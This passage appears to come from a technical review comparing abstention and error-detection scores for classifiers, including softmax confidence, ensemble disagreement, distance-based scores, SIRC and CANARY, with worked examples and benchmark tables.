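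Averaged over all eight image categories, nearest examples did better than entropy on four of the five designs trained from scratch, but entropy did better on four of the five after pretraining. The pretraining used ImageNet, which was also a source of the pictures outside the ten classes, so the pretrained networks had probably already seen similar objects, or even the same pictures.

None of the networks trained from scratch was close to safe. The published results for the Swin Transformer imply that with entropy it acted correctly on 363 of the 900 images and gave a harmful answer on 502, while with nearest examples it acted correctly on 526 and gave a harmful answer on 257. These comparisons also depend on how the researchers converted each score into a probability, because a score could rank the images well and still get a poor result if its scale was wrong.

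### Better outlier detection, worse abstention

A study of fetal ultrasound shows that a score can detect unfamiliar images but fail to prevent errors. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained 160 ResNet-50 networks, five for each combination of four tasks and eight ways of computing uncertainty. The clinically relevant task was to recognise which part of the body a scan shows. The other three were to identify the scanner, the type of image and the mother's body-mass group.

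The scanner networks were the best at detecting scans from other clinics with almost every uncertainty method. But the body-part classifier generally had a higher average accuracy over all coverage levels when it abstained based on its own uncertainty rather than theirs. A thigh bone can be easy to recognise on a scan from an unfamiliar machine, so rejecting the scan can discard a correct answer.

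When the shift was in the anatomy, the body-part networks were clearly the best detectors on one collection and nearly as good as the scanner networks on the other. Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose. An engineer who wants to be alerted when a clinic's images change needs good shift detection, while a clinic that refers uncertain cases to a doctor needs good abstention.

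The same conflict can arise between two scores from a single network. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compared energy with softmax confidence on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants from outside those classes as outliers. Energy was better at separating familiar images from outliers, but this was because the network's mistakes on familiar images received scores closer to those of its correct answers. Outliers were no easier to tell from correct answers, so a system that used energy to abstain would have accepted more errors.

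### Disagreement and confidence at equal coverage

*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention rules on heart signals instead of images. A public defibrillator has to determine whether a patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock, and chest compressions distort the signal. The system uses three small convolutional networks that differ only in the share of shockable rhythms in their training data (50%, 80% and 20%). The balanced network classifies the rhythm first, then the network biased towards that answer classifies it again. If the two answers differ, the system abstains.

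This rule was tested on 464 patients under twelve combinations of compression and noise, with every alternative made to abstain on the same number of recordings. The table gives the error rate on the answered recordings for two of these combinations.

| Abstention rule | Compressions only | Stronger compressions and all noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the biased network | 2.82% | 4.35% |
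| Probability close to the threshold | 2.94% | 4.82% |
| Small margin or high entropy | 3.30% | 5.28% |
| Vote of the three networks | 3.20% | 4.89% |

With two classes, confidence, margin and entropy normally rank inputs identically. They differ here because the system calls a rhythm shockable only if the predicted probability of that class is at least 0.70. A recording at 0.69 falls just short of being called shockable, but a recording at 0.50 is more uncertain when measured by entropy.

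Disagreement had the lowest error rate in all twelve conditions, but the difference is small. With compressions only, the system abstained on about 1.2% of 1,856 test recordings and avoided about two more errors than the best confidence rule. The twelve conditions reuse the same patients, so they are not independent confirmations. The result also doesn't show how the criteria compare at lower coverage, where a clinic might withhold a fifth of its cases.

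### Which errors each criterion catches

The table sorts the findings by type of error. Its entries come from different experiments, so they do not rank the rows. "Untested" means that none of the researchers named so far measured that case. The first two columns are the least certain, because most test sets mix ambiguous images with confident errors, giving one figure for both.

| Criterion | Ambiguous known class | Confident error on a known class | Shifted image | Novel class |
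|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Low when known classes share the probability | Missed by definition | Best or nearly best in most tests (Jaeger and colleagues) | Often beaten, but this depends on the network (Kim and colleagues) |
| Disagreement among networks | Present where classes overlap (Rabanser) | An ensemble catches some of them (Rabanser) | Better than confidence on noisy heart signals (Lim and colleagues); mixed on images | No clear advantage over average entropy (Jaeger and colleagues) |
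| Activation magnitude | Misses near ties between two large logits | Untested separately | Usually worse than softmax confidence (Shin and Kim) | Better on some convolutional networks, worse on many newer designs (Kim and colleagues) |
| Explanation similarity | Untested | Untested, apart from single examples (Dreyer and colleagues) | Untested for ranking errors | Better than energy on birds, slightly worse on ImageNet (Dreyer and colleagues) |
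| Distance to examples or prototypes | Untested separately | Untested separately | Worse than softmax confidence when used alone (Shin and Kim) | Better than entropy without pretraining, usually worse with it (Lee and colleagues) |

Softmax confidence has performed best on familiar classes, but it does poorly on confident errors and inputs from novel classes. A second score would be most useful if it flagged those cases without changing how the other inputs are ranked.

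### What the ideal score compares

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{correct})}{p(x \mid \text{wrong})},$$

which compares how probable the observed evidence is among correct predictions and among wrong ones. Of all the rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

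For example, suppose a pattern of features appears in 30% of a classifier's correct predictions and 10% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 3. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the odds of being right start at 4 to 1. The pattern multiplies them by 3, giving 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. A pattern found in 5% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones has a ratio of 0.25 and gives odds of 1 to 1. Ranking predictions by this ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by the probability of being right.

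Softmax confidence is optimal if, for every image, it equals the probability that the prediction for that image is correct. This condition is much stronger than calibration in the usual sense. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence cannot be used to rank images. If the classes below the top two also have almost no probability, the logit margin is optimal too, because it is then nearly the logarithm of the odds that the prediction is correct.

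The ratio can also be estimated from distances. Heng and Soh divide the labelled training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Let $u_i$ be the distance from a new image's features to the *i*-th nearest correct case and $v_i$ the distance to the *i*-th nearest error. Their score is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\ln v_i - \ln u_i\right).$$

If all the correct neighbours are at distance 2 and all the errors at distance 4, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. A short distance to correct cases indicates that such cases are dense nearby. The Trust Score also compares two distances, but it divides the examples by class instead of by whether the classifier was right. A second version of the new score assumes that the features are normally distributed and compares Mahalanobis distances.

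The likelihood ratios of two independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Heng and Soh therefore combine a distance score with the logit margin as $s_1 + \lambda s_2$. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of the evidence also multiply, and the scores must be logarithms of the ratios. Suppose one image has ratios of 8 and 1 and another has 3 and 3. The products are 8 and 9, so the second image is more trustworthy, but adding the raw ratios gives 9 and 6, which reverses the order.

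The scores were tested on CLIP, which matches images with text labels, and on EVA, a large image classifier trained with labels. The columns marked "sketches" combine ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes. The last column is for a language model tested on product reviews. The values are AURC in per cent.

| Score | CLIP, photographs | CLIP, with sketches | EVA, photographs | EVA, with sketches | Reviews, shifted |
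|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 9.1 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| Logit margin | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| Nearest examples, all together | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| Nearest correct cases against errors | 4.6 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| The same, plus logit margin | 4.0 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 13.8 |

On CLIP's photographs, separating correct cases from errors more than halved the distance score's AURC. But much of the combination's advantage over softmax confidence comes from the logit margin, which takes one subtraction and no stored examples. On EVA's photographs, adding the distances to the margin made almost no difference. Heng and Soh also report that their methods did best on a ResNet-50 and on novel classes.

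The method needs few labelled examples. With 0.1% of the ImageNet training images, or about one per class, the combination matched the margin alone on CLIP, and with 1% it did slightly better than the margin. But like the activation monitor SENA, it needs a record of the network's errors. That record may be short, and the errors in it may not resemble later ones.

Adding a score can also reduce performance. In Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard*, combining confidence, entropy and a distance score gave a lower AUROC than using entropy alone.

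### Adjusting confidence with a feature score

SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, tries to avoid such damage. It leaves softmax confidence almost unchanged for images with ordinary features and lowers the ranking of images whose features are unusual. With $p_{(1)}$ for the softmax confidence and *s* for a feature score that tends to be low on outliers, the combined score is

$$g(x) = -\left(1-p_{(1)}\right)\left(1+e^{-b(s-a)}\right).$$

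The first bracket is the softmax uncertainty, which is multiplied by the second bracket. The researchers used two feature scores: the feature norm and a residual that measures how far the features lie outside the main directions of the familiar images. They set *a* to three standard deviations below the average of *s* on familiar images and *b* to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no examples of outliers.

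SIRC multiplies an image's doubt, which is one minus its confidence, by a factor that grows as its feature score falls. The factor is 1.05 for an average score, 2 at three standard deviations below average and 8.4 at five. At five standard deviations below average, an image with a confidence of 0.95 has its doubt raised from 0.05 to 0.42. But if the confidence is 0.9999, the same factor raises the doubt to only 0.0008, so the image still ranks above an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.95. SIRC therefore does little about the most confident errors.

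Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax confidence on convolutional networks when the test data included new classes. Later tests under other conditions were less favourable. With CLIP on ImageNet photographs, Heng and Soh measured an AURC of 16.3% for SIRC and 9.1% for softmax confidence. These photographs contained no new classes, so SIRC's adjustment for outliers could only disrupt the ranking of images from known classes.

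### CANARY step by step

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to measure changes in the features that softmax confidence ignores. It uses an already trained network and works as follows:

1. Take the penultimate features of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them from every feature vector. In ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual *r* with 256 of the 768 dimensions.
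2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the softmax confidence in the same way to $s_m$, the share with a confidence no higher than that of the new image.
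4. Combine the two, with a weight *w* chosen on clean validation images:
$$g(x) = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

The percentiles put the two scores on a common scale, and the weight *w* controls how much the residual can change an image's rank. Suppose an image has the highest possible softmax percentile, 1, but a residual more atypical than those of 99.9% of correctly classified validation images. If *w* is 0.95, it ranks equal to an image with a perfectly typical residual and a softmax percentile of 0.70. If *w* is 0.70, that equivalent softmax percentile drops to 0.05.

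The design came from a factorial experiment in which the researchers varied three choices separately: how to compute the residual, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or with all training images. On ViT-B/16 with the distance score alone, the choice of comparison group had the largest effect, changing the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the residual and 1.5 for the distance measure. When the researchers combined the score with softmax confidence, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points.

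Softmax confidence contains most of what the class comparison measures. How well a score performs alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other scores. The class comparison still helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. On the same set, comparing with all the training images made ViT-B/16's ranking worse than it was with softmax confidence alone.

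The evidence for removing the 512 main directions is less clear. Shin and Kim argue that these directions mostly separate the classes and so repeat information already in the softmax output. But they found that the combined score hardly depended on how many directions they removed, which suggests this step matters less than their explanation implies.

### How much CANARY gains

The main test covered five networks and 77 altered versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 conditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them by E-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.0002. The table lists the average E-AURC for three of the networks.

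| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.0582 | 0.0614 | 0.0875 |
| SIRC with the feature norm | 0.0654 | 0.0627 | 0.0897 |
| SIRC with the residual | 0.0601 | 0.0593 | 0.0831 |
| CANARY | 0.0578 | 0.0569 | 0.0780 |

The reduction is 11% on EfficientNet-B4, 7% on ConvNeXt-B and less than 1% on ViT-B/16. AUROC on ViT-B/16 rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545, which means CANARY correctly ordered about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction.

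The 385 conditions are also less varied than their number suggests, because 375 of them are artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise at different strengths, applied to the same set of photographs. Small gains that recur across these corruptions show that the method is consistent, but they don't show that it will help on every kind of shift. The gains were larger on natural shifts, such as ImageNet-A and a collection of drawings and other renditions.

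CANARY helps most on networks whose softmax confidence is worst at ranking errors on clean images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data but different fine-tuning had clean AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865. CANARY raised the first model's average AUROC on shifted images by 0.08 percentage points and the second's by 0.42. An engineer can therefore estimate the benefit from validation data before adding the method. The chosen weight follows the same pattern, falling from 0.95 on the strongest networks to 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4.

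On CIFAR-100, CANARY beat softmax confidence in all 75 conditions with a ResNet-18 and in 61 of 75 with a WideResNet, where it lost the other 14 by tiny margins. Another distance-based detector had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks, but did much worse than softmax confidence on some ImageNet networks.

The check requires little extra memory and time. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and the check takes about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

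CANARY cannot catch an error whose features are typical of the wrong class. If a retriever's residual looks like that of an ordinary Labrador and the softmax confidence is high, neither score gives a reason to abstain.

### Attribution maps remain untested in combination

None of these combinations included the similarity of attribution maps. Xia and Bouganis used feature scores, Heng and Soh used distances between features, and none of the 19 scores that Shin and Kim compared with CANARY is based on an attribution map, so their experiments cannot show whether explanation similarity would improve on softmax confidence.

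The factorial experiment suggests some redundancy. At the last layer, the contributions in an explanation are the features multiplied by the predicted class's weights, and the same products determine that class's logit. An explanation from an earlier layer might add more. One could test this by repeating CANARY's fourth step with explanation similarity in place of the residual, choosing the weight on validation images, and counting the errors at equal coverage on the same network.
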